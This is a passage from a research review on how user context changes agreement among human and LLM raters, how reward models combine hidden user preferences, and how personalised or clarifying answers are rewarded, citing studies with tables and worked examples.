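The models in the 2024 query study invented their users, so they had no original words to distort.

### Uncertainty within one rater and conflict between raters

Added context can make each rater more certain while increasing disagreement between raters. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) measured certainty and disagreement separately by having each rater mark a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. They call the width of a rater's range "ambiguity" and treat less overlap between raters' ranges as more disagreement.

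On a scale from 0 to 1, let rater *i* accept every score from l_i to u_i. With *N* raters, the two measures for an item are

ambiguity = (1/N) Σ_i (u_i − l_i)

disagreement = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} [overlap_ij − (u_j − l_j)],

where overlap_ij is the share of rater *i*'s range that also falls inside rater *j*'s range. The formula subtracts the width of *j*'s range because wide ranges overlap a good deal by chance.

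For example, one comment in the study reads "Look it up on google yourself. You are an adult. lol." Suppose two raters who see only this comment both accept any toxicity score from 0.1 to 0.9. Ambiguity is 0.8 and disagreement is −0.2, meaning they agree somewhat more than chance. They then read the comment it replies to. One settles on 0.1 to 0.3 because the reply seems like friendly teasing, and the other on 0.7 to 0.9 because it seems like contempt. Ambiguity drops to 0.2, but disagreement rises to +0.2. The context narrowed each rater's range but exposed a difference in what they count as toxic.

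Chen and Zhang tested this by having people rate 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity. In each condition, 25 crowd workers rated ten items each, so an item had about five ratings. The context was an example sentence for each word or, for a comment, the comment it replied to. In a third condition, raters saw no context but received extra guidelines, which other workers had written after discussing their disagreements.

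| Effect of adding context | Word similarity | Comment toxicity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ambiguity, most ambiguous tenth of items | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Disagreement, all items | +2.06% | +3.54% |

The first row covers only five items per task, which the researchers chose for their high ambiguity in the first round. Extreme scores tend to move back towards the average when new people rate the same items, so some of the drop may have happened without any context. The result for all 50 items avoids this problem, and it also shows that context significantly reduced ambiguity in both tasks.

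The study gives good evidence that context makes individual raters more certain, but only weak evidence that it can make them disagree more with each other. The rise in disagreement didn't reach the researchers' threshold of p < 0.01 in either task, although the toxicity result came fairly close (p = 0.026). The disagreement score can also be zero or negative, which makes a percentage change hard to interpret.

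The extra guidelines cut disagreement by 22.2% for the five most disputed word pairs and by 11.2% for the five most disputed comments, but had no significant effect on disagreement or ambiguity across all items. They also increased ambiguity for the disputed word pairs, perhaps because rules such as counting antonyms as similar gave people more to consider.

Context sometimes made individual raters less certain as well. Most people who see "bank" and "money" together think of a financial institution. The example sentence for "bank" described a man sitting on a river bank, and raters who saw it gave wider ranges. Chen and Zhang regard this as desirable because it reflects a real increase in uncertainty. But they had picked a sense at random when a word had several, so the sentence introduced a reading that raters had not expected.

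The 2024 query study recorded one verdict per rater, so it can't separate a rater's own indecision from disagreement between raters. If context gave three undecided raters firm but opposing preferences, the agreement rate could stay the same or fall, even though their votes had become more meaningful.

### When more context should help

These experiments suggest that context raises agreement when it supplies a fact that raters need and that points towards one verdict. For example, knowing that the user asked for a comedy helps a rater judge whether a horror film is relevant. More context is less likely to help when raters already know enough, when parts of the context conflict, or when raters disagree about the standard. For example, a rater who knows exactly what the user said may still have no rule for scoring a repeated recommendation.

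Results from LLM judges fit the idea that context matters most when it fills a gap. When Alloula and colleagues gave safety judges extra information, the judges kept the same verdict on more than 70% of requests. The judges changed their verdicts about twice as often on requests with recent slang as on the more familiar multilingual requests. Within both sets, verdicts changed less often when a request's words were common in large collections of web text, a rough measure of familiarity.

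Extra material can also distract a judge from better evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge looked for errors in news summaries. Seeing the original article raised its balanced accuracy from 0.565 to 0.769, where 0.5 is chance. Adding a correct summary written by a person lowered it to 0.618, because the judge began to flag true sentences that the human summary had left out. In another of the paper's tests, the judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors with only the most relevant 11% of the source text.

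But a small extract is not always enough. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of a user's history five LLM judges saw before deciding whether a reply used that history properly. The table shows how often the judges wrongly objected to a correct reply.

| History shown to the judge | Average false alarm rate |
|---|---:|
| None, only the current request | 22.1% |
| The previous six turns | 30.6% |
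| Only the turns with relevant evidence | 24.0% |
| Full history, with those turns highlighted | 12.5% |

Judges raised more false alarms with six turns of history than with none. One possible reason is that correct replies often relied on something the user had said earlier, which looked like an unsupported assumption to a judge that saw only recent turns. Removing relevant turns from the history raised the false alarm rate by 55.2 points, while removing the same number of unrelated turns changed it by only 2.0 points.

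Judges also needed the surrounding conversation. They raised almost twice as many false alarms when they saw only the relevant turns as when they saw the full history with those turns highlighted. This differs from the result for source documents, perhaps because a preference can expire or apply to only one task, while a sentence in a news article usually keeps its meaning on its own.

These newer experiments vary the amount of context, but they measure the accuracy of LLM judges instead of agreement between people. Liu and colleagues had two people judge 200 replies, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.72, but both always saw the full history. Kempermann and colleagues put one, three or five facts in the user's prompt, while the judge with context always had the user's full profile. For highly vulnerable users, the gap between safety scores with and without the profile shrank from about two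 points to one. That experiment shows what happens when the answering model learns more.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) measures agreement between LLM judges of how AI agents handle private information. Agreement rose for every pair of judges when they saw people's ratings of other responses to the same prompt. Those ratings, much like the guidelines in Chen and Zhang's study, show the judges what standard to apply, whereas facts about the user do not.

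The best amount of context for underspecified queries is unknown, because Malaviya and colleagues never varied the number of follow-up question-answer pairs. This would be fairly easy to test, because the questions are already ranked by importance. Researchers could show raters the first pair, the first three or all nine, with the same instructions each time. If agreement peaked at three, the remaining pairs were probably adding conflicts or distractions. A rater choosing a pumpkin pie recipe may need to know that the user can't eat gluten, but six more preferences about layout and tone could cause disagreement among raters who would otherwise have agreed.

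## Whether context moves rewards from generic to fitted answers

When nobody knows who is asking, a generic answer can be the best choice. Suppose healthy people and people with high blood pressure ask a question about coffee equally often. An answer fitted to one group is worth 10 to that group and 2 to the other, while a generic answer is worth 7 to both. The generic answer has the highest average value, 7 compared with 6 for either fitted answer.

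| Answer | Healthy asker | Asker with high blood pressure | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benefits of coffee | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Warning about blood pressure | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Generic answer covering both | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A rater who weighs all the possible askers should therefore choose the generic answer. Once the rater learns that the asker has high blood pressure, the warning wins 10 to 7.

The generic answer loses its advantage if one type of user is common enough. When a share *p* of askers are healthy, the benefits answer scores 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*, on average. This exceeds the generic answer's 7 once *p* is above 62.5%. At 80%, the benefits answer averages 8.4, so a rater without context should prefer it, even though it fails one asker in five. Raters who lack context can therefore reward either a hedged answer or one written for the majority.

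These calculations assume that raters average over users. A rater may instead imagine one asker and choose the answer that suits that person. If 55% of raters imagine someone healthy, the benefits answer beats the generic one by 55 votes to 45, although its average value is only 6.4. Raters who each imagine one user favour the majority's answer once that majority passes 50%, while raters who average prefer the generic answer until the majority reaches 62.5%. Malaviya and colleagues (2024) didn't ask raters whom they had in mind, so their study can't show how common each approach is.

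Language models seem to guess more often than they hedge, at least on factual questions. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined 471 answers to prompts that left out what the question referred to. Only 5.7% first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information, and 52% were wrong. The experiment didn't test whether the models guessed the most common meaning, or whether their training had rewarded guessing.

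### How a reward model combines different users

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a reward model learns when its training data mixes votes made for different users. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, including the user a rater imagines, the rater's own tastes, and the criterion the rater applies.

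By this definition, context can stay hidden even when raters see it. If raters know that an asker has high blood pressure but the training data records only the query and the two answers, the reward model still receives a mixture of votes for benefits and warnings. The reward model needs the context too if its rewards are to depend on the user.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard reward models combine hidden contexts by a voting rule called Borda count. For a set *A* of possible answers, the Borda count of answer *a* is

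BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b P(raters prefer a to b),

where the sum includes *a* itself, which counts as a half. An answer gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

Now suppose there are three equally common types of user, with one fitted answer for each type and one generic answer. The values are the same as before.

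- **Generic against fitted:** two of the three types prefer the generic answer, so it wins with probability 2/3.
- **Fitted against fitted:** each answer wins with its own type, and the third type is indifferent, so the probability is 1/2.

The generic answer's Borda count is (1/2 + 3 × 2/3) / 4, or 0.625. Each fitted answer scores (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 4, or about 0.458, so the reward model gives the generic answer the highest reward. With only two equally common types, every answer has a Borda count of 0.5, and the reward model gives them all the same reward even though the generic answer is better on average.

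Borda count also ignores how much better one answer is than another. If the generic answer in the three-type example were worth only 3 to everyone, each fitted answer would have a higher average value, about 4.7. But no vote would change, because 3 is still more than the 2 a rater gets from a poorly fitted answer. The generic answer would keep the highest reward even though it was barely useful to anybody.

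Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the neglected users are a minority. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from students, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income students prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. The information would slightly inconvenience them and greatly help the poorer students, but the reward model learns to discourage it because more people vote against it.

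Reward models rank answers in the same order as their average values when hidden context adds the same pattern of random variation to every answer, under mild conditions on that variation. A choice between generic and fitted answers breaks this assumption, because a fitted answer is worth 10 to some users and 2 to others, while the generic answer is worth 7 to everyone. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

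The researchers propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. In the coffee example, the fitted answers would have wide ranges and the generic answer a narrow one, which could alert developers that information is missing. The researchers also tried judging answers by the low end of the range, and tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. One version of the reward model then preferred the harmful answer on 13% of jailbreaks, down from 32%.

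That caution is useful for harmful requests, but in the coffee example it would favour the generic answer, whose worst result is 7, over fitted answers whose worst result is 2. So a reward model can detect missing context and still reward hedging until somebody supplies it.

### Misjudging the user and misjudging the answer

Even a judge that knows who is asking may fail to reward a fitted answer. The error bound that Pitis and colleagues derived for a single context has a more general version, which separates these problems when several kinds of user might have written the query. For each possible context *z*, let p(z) be its true probability and p̂(z) the judge's estimate. With Δ and Δ̂ again standing for the true and estimated differences in value between two answers, the judge's error in the average difference has the limit

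|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ_z p(z)|Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ_z |Δ̂_z||p(z) − p̂(z)|.

The sum containing |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| measures the judge's error in evaluating the answers for a known user, and the sum containing |p(z) − p̂(z)| measures its error in estimating who is likely to be asking.

If half of the askers are healthy, the benefits answer is on average 1 point worse than the generic answer, because it is 3 points better for a healthy asker and 5 points worse for a patient. A judge that scores both cases correctly but overestimates the share of healthy askers at 80% will estimate the average difference as 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5, or +1.4, and choose the benefits answer. Its error of 2.4 points comes entirely from misjudging who is asking, and giving it the asker's health removes the error.

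Another judge might know that half of the askers are healthy but give the benefits answer only 6 for them, perhaps because it penalises answers without caveats. This judge would still prefer the generic answer, by 7 to 6, when told that the asker is healthy. Context can therefore move rewards towards fitted answers only if judges recognise that those answers are better for the askers they fit.

More specific context makes the judge's task easier but is harder to infer from the query. Pitis and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which the context names the preferred answer. The judge then has nothing left to decide, but inferring that context would be as difficult as writing the answer.

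### What raters said about their choices

The 2024 study offers some evidence that raters look for different things when they have context. Malaviya and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the reasons that people and LLM judges wrote for their judgments into surface-level reasons (clarity, conciseness, style, formatting, tone or length) and content-level reasons (relevance, correctness, completeness, level of detail or "context adherence"). With context, the share of surface-level reasons fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

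The researchers conclude that context can help raters avoid relying on surface features. This is plausible, since a rater who knows nothing about the user has less to judge by besides correctness and presentation. But the way reasons are categorized makes the fall in surface-level reasons hard to interpret. Raters can't cite adherence to a context they haven't seen, so adding context gives them a new content-level reason to cite without necessarily changing how they choose.

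Many of the follow-up answers were about presentation. Without context, a rater might write that an answer has a clear numbered list, which counts as a surface-level reason. With context, the same rater might write that the answer has the numbered list the user asked for, which GPT-4o could code as context adherence. If about six in every hundred reasons changed category this way, they would account for the whole effect. Length and level of detail are similarly hard to separate. Calling an answer "short" is a surface-level reason, but saying it has the brief overview the user wanted may be a content-level one.

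The checklist instructions also pushed raters towards such wording, and the LLM judges had to mention the context in their reasons. Those judges gave their verdicts first, so their reasons may also be after-the-fact justifications. A stronger test would use the verdicts, for instance by checking whether the longer or more heavily formatted answer won less often once raters had context.

Even if context made raters rely less on surface features, they wouldn't necessarily be rewarding fitted answers. When only the raters saw the context, they could reward an answer that happened to suit the user, but neither model had the context needed to fit its answer to that user.

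### Answers that cover several readings and answers that ask

A model that lacks context can also ask for it. In the coffee example, a clarifying question that leads to the right fitted answer is worth 10 points, minus a deduction for the trouble of replying. It beats the generic answer if the deduction is less than 3 points. A rater who sees only the clarifying question has to imagine the rest of the conversation, and may prefer a complete answer.

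LLM judges seem to prefer complete answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to separate replies that covered several readings of an underspecified prompt from replies that asked for clarification. The prompts came from CocoNot, a dataset of requests that models arguably shouldn't simply carry out. An LLM judge, scoring each reply alone, gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that covered several readings and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification.

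They found a similar pattern in WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests scored by an LLM judge. They examined the 50 prompts that their reward model predicted would be most divisive. In eight, underspecification caused the disagreement, and in six of those at least one model asked for clarification. The clarifying reply lost in five of those six. This is very little data, since at least five losses would occur about 11% of the time if each outcome were a coin toss.

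The CocoNot result is based on more replies, but it doesn't prove that the judge was wrong. A reply that covers several readings may contain the information the user needs, which a clarifying question doesn't yet provide. The replies may also have differed in quality in other ways. The scores do show that a model trained on this judge's scores would be rewarded more for covering several readings than for asking which one the user meant.

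Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that ordinary preference data teaches models to assume what a user means instead of asking. Raters usually compare only the next reply, so they may choose a complete answer that presumes too much over a useful question. The researchers proposed letting each rater answer the clarifying question and see the model's final answer before judging the exchange. They tested this with simulated users, each of whom had one expected answer to a factual question.

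For each query, a model wrote six clarifying questions. In one version, a conventional reward model ranked the questions without seeing what happened next. In another, the ranking depended on how many simulated users got the answer they expected. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked questions. The table shows F1 scores (0 to 100) for the final answers to 1,960 test questions.

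| Base model | Answers directly | Asks, before preference training | Asks, trained on the conventional reward | Asks, trained on the outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Rewarding clarifying questions based on what happens after the user supplies context improved scores by 4.4 to 5.6 points over the conventional reward. This is good evidence that such rewards can teach a model to ask better questions. It is weaker evidence about why models ask so few, because both versions of the training ranked clarifying questions only against one another.

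Part of the gain may also have other causes. The conventional reward model was trained for general chat, while the outcome reward used the expected answers to similar factual questions. Scores rose even on unambiguous questions, which had only one accepted answer, from 31.0 to 38.3 for Llama 2. The simulated users also knew the answer they wanted, so their replies may have contained hints, even though the researchers discarded any reply that stated the answer.

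The researchers also trained models that could either ask a clarifying question or answer directly. When both choices satisfied the same number of simulated users, the training favoured the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. The Llama 2 version asked for clarification on 56% of queries and scored 24.3, which was better than always answering directly but well below always asking.

Not all users want to be asked for context. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 11 people tried versions of an AI system that differed in how they sought context about health questions. Some liked being asked because it led to more relevant results. Others felt their needs didn't require narrowing down and found the ordinary answers comprehensive. When asked about length, participants tended to say they valued longer, more complete answers. A preference for broad answers may therefore be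 partly genuine, not just a result of raters lacking context.

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model to list up to five interpretations of a request, each with its own answer, so that the response would keep the breadth of a generic answer while each part fit one reading. For example, a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" could apply the budget to both genres or only to thrillers, and the model writes a separate database query for each.

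When a request is ambiguous and has several accepted answers, the reward is the share of those answers that the model gives. When a request has only one accepted answer, the reward is the share of the model's answers that are correct. A model therefore gets 1/3 for giving one of three accepted answers to an ambiguous request, or for adding two wrong answers to the correct one on a clear request. The trained model covered more accepted answers than the methods it was compared with.

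This approach lets a reward credit several fitted answers without knowing the user, but it needs a short list of distinct readings. Saparina and Lapata suggest that clarifying questions may be better when a query has more than five readings. Even the pumpkin pie query had more than five combinations of dietary needs and serving sizes.

None of these experiments directly tests whether context moves rewards from generic to fitted answers. The raters' explanations show only which reasons they mentioned, and the CocoNot and WildBench results compare covering several readings of a query with asking a clarifying question. A direct test would compare a hedged answer with a fitted one, first without context and then with it.

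### A closer test with user profiles

In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to this one. They took 1,000 requests from a popular Chinese AI assistant and had seven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answer each request twice, once using a profile of the user and once without it. A reward model then compared the two answers, with or without seeing the same profile. It judged each pair in both orders to reduce position bias.

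The reward model preferred the answer written without a profile in 62.5% of comparisons when its input left out the profile, and in 54.8% when its input included it. The answers were the same in both cases, so the 7.7-point drop came from adding the profile to the reward model's input.

The researchers also replaced the true profile with a scrambled one, which removed 57% of the change. About 4.4 of the 7.7 points therefore depended on having the right profile. Hong and colleagues conclude that the change comes from matching the profile to the user, not from the mere presence of profile text. The control supports the claim that matching matters, but the other 3.3 points apparently appeared even with the scrambled profile.

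This is the best evidence that context moves rewards in the expected direction, but the move was too small for the profile-based answers to win overall. The results also varied greatly with users' feedback habits.

| User's feedback habit | Profile-based answer preferred |
|---|---:|
| Expressive | 62.8% |
| Critical | 61.3% |
| Lenient | 43.9% |
| Silent | 39.5% |
| Light | 38.1% |
| **All users** | **45.2%** |

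Silent and light users made up about two thirds of the sample, so they dominated the overall figure. When the researchers gave every group equal weight, the two kinds of answer were almost exactly level. The reward model may also predict silent users' tastes less accurately, because they leave little feedback to train it on.

Another explanation is that many profile-based answers were simply worse. Six of the seven models systematically shortened their answers when they had a profile, and the more a model shortened them, the less often the reward model preferred them (a correlation of 0.96). GPT-5.5 was the exception, and its profile-based answers won between 57% and 72% of comparisons in each of the five groups. If the reward model prefers longer answers in general, length explains some of its apparent preference for unprofiled answers.

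The profiles were also much less informative than the contexts in the 2024 study. They recorded seven broad traits: feedback habits, age, the price level of the user's device, how heavily the user relied on AI, life stage, region and education. Knowing that someone is a well-educated city dweller with an expensive phone, for example, tells you little about whether they can drink coffee. An answer written without a profile also isn't necessarily generic, because the model could still use details from the request or the earlier conversation.

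Profiles were more useful when there was no earlier conversation. The reward model preferred profile-based answers in 50.2% of those cases, compared with 41.2% when previous messages were available and 39.6% after four or more earlier turns. This fits the idea that context matters most when the query leaves out the most information, though long conversations may also differ in other ways.

### When a personalised answer isn't better

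The coffee example assumes that a fitted answer is worth more to its user than a generic one, but models don't always write fitted answers that good. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had people compare generic answers with answers written using facts about a user. The raters saw those facts, which a majority of raters had already judged relevant to the prompt, and still rated 54.6% of the personalised answers as no better than the generic ones.

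Answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged only slightly above neutral on a five-point scale, while personalisation made some open models' answers worse. The three raters judged on behalf of strangers, and the researchers had paired users with prompts those users hadn't written. Someone who needed the answer might have valued the changes more. The raters always saw the facts about the user, so the experiment also can't show how many personalised answers they would have preferred without seeing those facts.

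LLM judges gave higher ratings to personalised answers than people did. Several open models favoured answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, such as an interest in machine learning, while people rated answers with and without such mentions almost the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead scored answers with explicit mentions 0.39 points lower. An LLM judge given context can therefore reward an answer for mentioning that context, whether or not the answer uses it well.

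Some judges reward answers that only appear personalised. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told Qwen 3.5 to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no facts about the user. An LLM judge of personalisation gave these answers an average of 1.78 on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.81 for ordinary answers. The instruction more than doubled the average score, although both averages were very low.

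Spohn and colleagues designed a reward that avoids this problem. Their judge measures only how strongly an answer shows each of several traits, such as persuasiveness. It doesn't decide whether the user would like them. The reward for an answer *y* to user *u* is

r = Σ_j w_uj J_j(y),

where J_j(y) is the judge's score for trait *j* and w_uj is the user's preference for that trait, which is negative if the user dislikes it. The researchers assign these preferences at random, so each trait is as likely to be disliked as liked. An answer written without information about the user then has an expected reward of zero, even if the judge overrates a particular trait, because the positive and negative weights cancel.

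Under this reward, a model can do better than zero on average only by learning what the user likes. The most reliable method predicted the user's strongest preference from earlier messages and told the model to follow it. With Qwen 3.5, the number of users for whom this method's answers beat the ordinary ones was 1.79 times the number for whom they did worse. The random preferences make this a clean but artificial test of adaptation, so it can't show how often real users would choose a fitted answer over a good generic one.

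### Giving reward models the user's context

For training to favour fitted answers, the reward model has to use context accurately. Hong and colleagues tested this on 800 pairs of answers for which they knew the user's choice. Their own reward model was 76.9% accurate without a profile and 81.9% accurate with one. The gain came entirely from pairs whose answers differed in style or in how well they respected long-term preferences.

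| Why the user's choice was better | Reward model without profile | Reward model with profile | Average change across 19 systems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recognised the user's current state | 86.5% | 86.5% | −0.7 points |
| Inferred the user's underlying need | 80.5% | 80.5% | −1.9 points |
| Matched the user's style | 62.0% | 76.0% | +10.7 points |
| Respected a long-term preference | 78.5% | 84.5% | +1.7 points |

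The 19 systems include this reward model and 18 general language models used as judges. All of them judged style more accurately when they saw the profile, but on average they were slightly less accurate at recognising the user's state or need. This is unsurprising, since a profile of broad traits gives little information about what someone needs when making a particular request. The follow-up answers in the 2024 study often stated the need directly, so they could have a larger effect on whether a reward model favours a fitted answer.

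Other tests have found that reward models often choose the wrong answer even with enough information. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) used pairs of answers in which the user's values and style preferences always determined the better one. With all of that context, the most accurate reward model was right only 75% of the time. In one case, GPT-4.1 Mini chose a response that affirmed religious faith for a user who had said that God was not important in their life. It chose correctly when prompted to reason step by step. Pitis and colleagues' bound includes this kind of error, which remains after a judge learns who is asking.

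A reward model that does well on general questions may not be able to judge how well an answer fits a particular user. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) evaluated a model that ranked first on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. That model scored higher than most general language models on general questions, but reward models did worse than those language models on questions that depended on the user.

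Training on human judgments of personalised answers hasn't solved the problem yet. Zhang, Liu and August trained several small reward models on their raters' scores, but the models' predictions correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3. The raters' scores correlated with one another at just 0.325, so the models had no consistent standard to learn. The researchers suggest that reward models may need to learn what each user prefers instead of predicting an average judgment.

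That may not require much data. Pitis and colleagues found that a written profile inferred from 16 to 32 of a user's choices could help predict that user's other preferences. Such a profile could give the reward model context that the query leaves out, without asking the user questions each time. But it would mostly capture lasting tastes, so it could miss that a person who usually likes short answers needs a long one about coffee after a new diagnosis.

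## How one answer is rated for different users

Another way to measure the effect of context is to keep the answer the same and change only the description of the person receiving it. Suppose a judge rates an answer about the benefits of coffee 5 out of 5 for a healthy adult and 2 out of 5 for someone with high blood pressure. The answer is the same, so the three-point difference must come from how the judge rated it.

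If s(y, u) is the score of answer *y* for user *u*, the quantity of interest is

s(y, u₁) − s(y, u₂).

A judge that favors long answers will tend to raise an answer's score by the same amount for both users, so this bias cancels out when the scores are compared. Random variation and stereotypes about one kind of user don't cancel out. A difference larger than random variation would explain therefore shows that the judge treats the two users differently, but not that the judge is right about what they need.

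### Which users GPT-4o's default answers suit

Malaviya and colleagues used this design to find out which users a model's default answers fit best. They listed twelve attributes, including expertise, age, culture and economic situation, and gave each four or five possible values. For expertise, the values ranged from "complete beginner" to "expert".

GPT-4o then searched 23,935 benchmark queries for those where an attribute mattered but the query didn't reveal its value. For up to 1,000 queries per attribute, GPT-4o wrote an answer from the query alone, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated from 1 to 5 how relevant that answer was for each value of the attribute.

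The answers scored higher for people with a basic understanding of the topic than for experts. They also scored higher for Western cultural contexts, middle and high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. Malaviya and colleagues describe this as a possible bias towards "WEIRD" users, a psychology term for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Training on votes that lack context could produce such a bias if most raters imagine the same kind of asker. But none of the experiment's twelve attributes covers industrialisation or democracy.

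To check the model judge, the researchers had people rate the default answers to 75 queries, 25 for each of three attributes. The rank correlation between human and model ratings was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for economic situation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Squaring these correlations shows that one set of ranks accounts for about 42%, 28% and 8% of the variation in the other.

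The finding about age therefore has reasonable support, the one about culture is tentative, and the one about income rests almost entirely on Gemini's ratings. Even the higher correlations may make the judge look more reliable than it is. If they pool ratings from different queries, some of the agreement could come from answers that were good or bad for every group. Malaviya and colleagues say that the conclusion needs stronger correlations.

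The wording of the attributes also affects what the ratings mean. The question about culture was which perspective "should be considered in the response", so a low score for "Indigenous culture" may only mean that the answer didn't discuss Indigenous perspectives. The economic options were low, middle and high income plus "budget-conscious", which describes many people on good incomes. Gemini also rated all the values in a single reply, which may have led it to contrast them.

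*The Culture Within* (2026) supports the cultural finding using a different method. It tested Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on cultural norms and found that they treated English-speaking countries' norms as the default. Users elsewhere had to supply context that users in those countries didn't need, and naming the country was often not enough. Even on items where a model gave the correct answer in a constrained format, LLM judges found its free response aligned with the norm only 65% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

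### Whether adapted answers serve everyone equally

A poor default matters less if the model adapts well once it knows about the user. To test this, Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o write a separate answer for each value of a user attribute. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated every answer for the user it was meant for, and the researchers took the difference between the highest and lowest ratings for each query. Ratings of 5, 5, 3, 3 and 2 give a difference of 3, while equal ratings give 0.

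GPT-4o served some users considerably better than others. The differences were largest for length and level of detail, and also fairly large for gender and age. The researchers conclude that the model often gave answers that were too simple or too wordy for the user's request.

The rating scale may have caused some of the unevenness in length. It reserved a 5 for answers with "thorough and useful information" and gave a 3 to answers that lacked thoroughness or depth. A one-sentence explanation of how antibiotics work can't be thorough, so it could lose points even when the user wanted only one sentence. The scale included an instruction to take the context into account, but it is unclear how far Gemini, the judge, relaxed its standard for short answers.

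Taking the largest difference also makes random variation look like unfairness. Suppose five adapted answers are equally good and the judge gives each a 4 or a 5 at random. The highest and lowest ratings will differ by a point on about 94% of queries. A difference of three or four points would be much harder to explain this way. Because both the answers and the users differ, this test also can't distinguish a weak answer from the judge rating more strictly for certain users.

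### The same advice for more and less vulnerable users

Kempermann and colleagues kept the answers fixed and measured safety instead of relevance. Their study first appeared in December 2025 and was published at a conference in July 2026. It covered four health themes (diet, mental health, substance use and family care) and four financial ones (small investments, savings, debt and major purchases such as a home).

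The researchers collected about 2,700 Reddit posts and used language models to select those asking for advice and rewrite them as general questions without personal details. They kept six questions per theme, such as "How do I decide whether to move a parent into assisted living or not?" GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them.

People with postgraduate degrees and self-reported experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of hypothetical clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 factors, including income, debt, health, family and education. The researchers kept three profiles for each level and theme, or 72 in all.

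The o3 judge scored the answer with and without a user profile. Each time, it rated the likelihood of harm, its severity and the adequacy of the answer's safeguards, then combined these ratings into an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

| Advice and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Health** | | | | |
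| GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| **Finance** | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |

Safety scores for highly vulnerable users fell by about two points, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe", for every model in both domains. Scores for users with low vulnerability held steady or rose, by up to 0.7 points for financial advice.

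The profiles changed how safe the advice looked but not how the models ranked. GPT-5 came first, Gemini second and Claude third in all eight comparisons, though often by small margins. Without the profiles, an evaluator could have ranked these three models about as well, but would have badly misjudged whether the advice was safe enough for vulnerable people.

In one of the paper's examples, a model answered a question about losing weight without a gym by recommending a calorie deficit, weekly weighing and regular waist measurements. The judge gave this answer a 5 without a user profile. The same answer could be dangerous for the user described in the profile, a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia, because such tracking could trigger a relapse. The answer advised people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only at the end.

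The second example is less convincing. A delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. The answer suggests putting the money in a savings account while deciding, then building an emergency fund and paying off expensive debt. Kempermann and colleagues call the first step financially damaging, because the card charges over 20% interest while savings earn about 4%. At those rates, keeping $3,500 in savings for a month instead of paying off the card costs the driver about $47. They also argue that terms such as "CD ladder" could overwhelm someone with little financial knowledge, which is plausible but harder to quantify.

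### How closely the two prompts match

Kempermann and colleagues say they changed the judge's prompt only minimally when they added the profile. The full prompts differ in two ways that could affect the scores.

The prompt with the profile allowed the judge, o3, to score an answer one point higher for low-vulnerability users and one point lower for high-vulnerability users. If o3 always subtracted the point for high-vulnerability users, the profiles themselves account for a drop of about 1.1 points for health advice and 0.8 for finance, instead of 2.1 and 1.8. The increases for low-vulnerability users are all smaller than one point, so this adjustment could explain them entirely.

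Scores for users with medium vulnerability provide a cleaner test because neither adjustment applied to them. These scores fell by an average of 0.8 points for health advice and 0.2 for financial advice. The health result suggests that the judge did respond to the facts in the profiles.

The other difference, which affects every user, is in the scale for safeguards. With the profile, generic warnings that didn't account for the user's particular vulnerabilities earned only a 4, and a 7 required protections that addressed all of the user's constraints. A model that knows nothing about the user can hardly earn a 7, so part of the drop may come from judging a generic answer by the standard for a tailored one.

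### Putting some of the facts in the question

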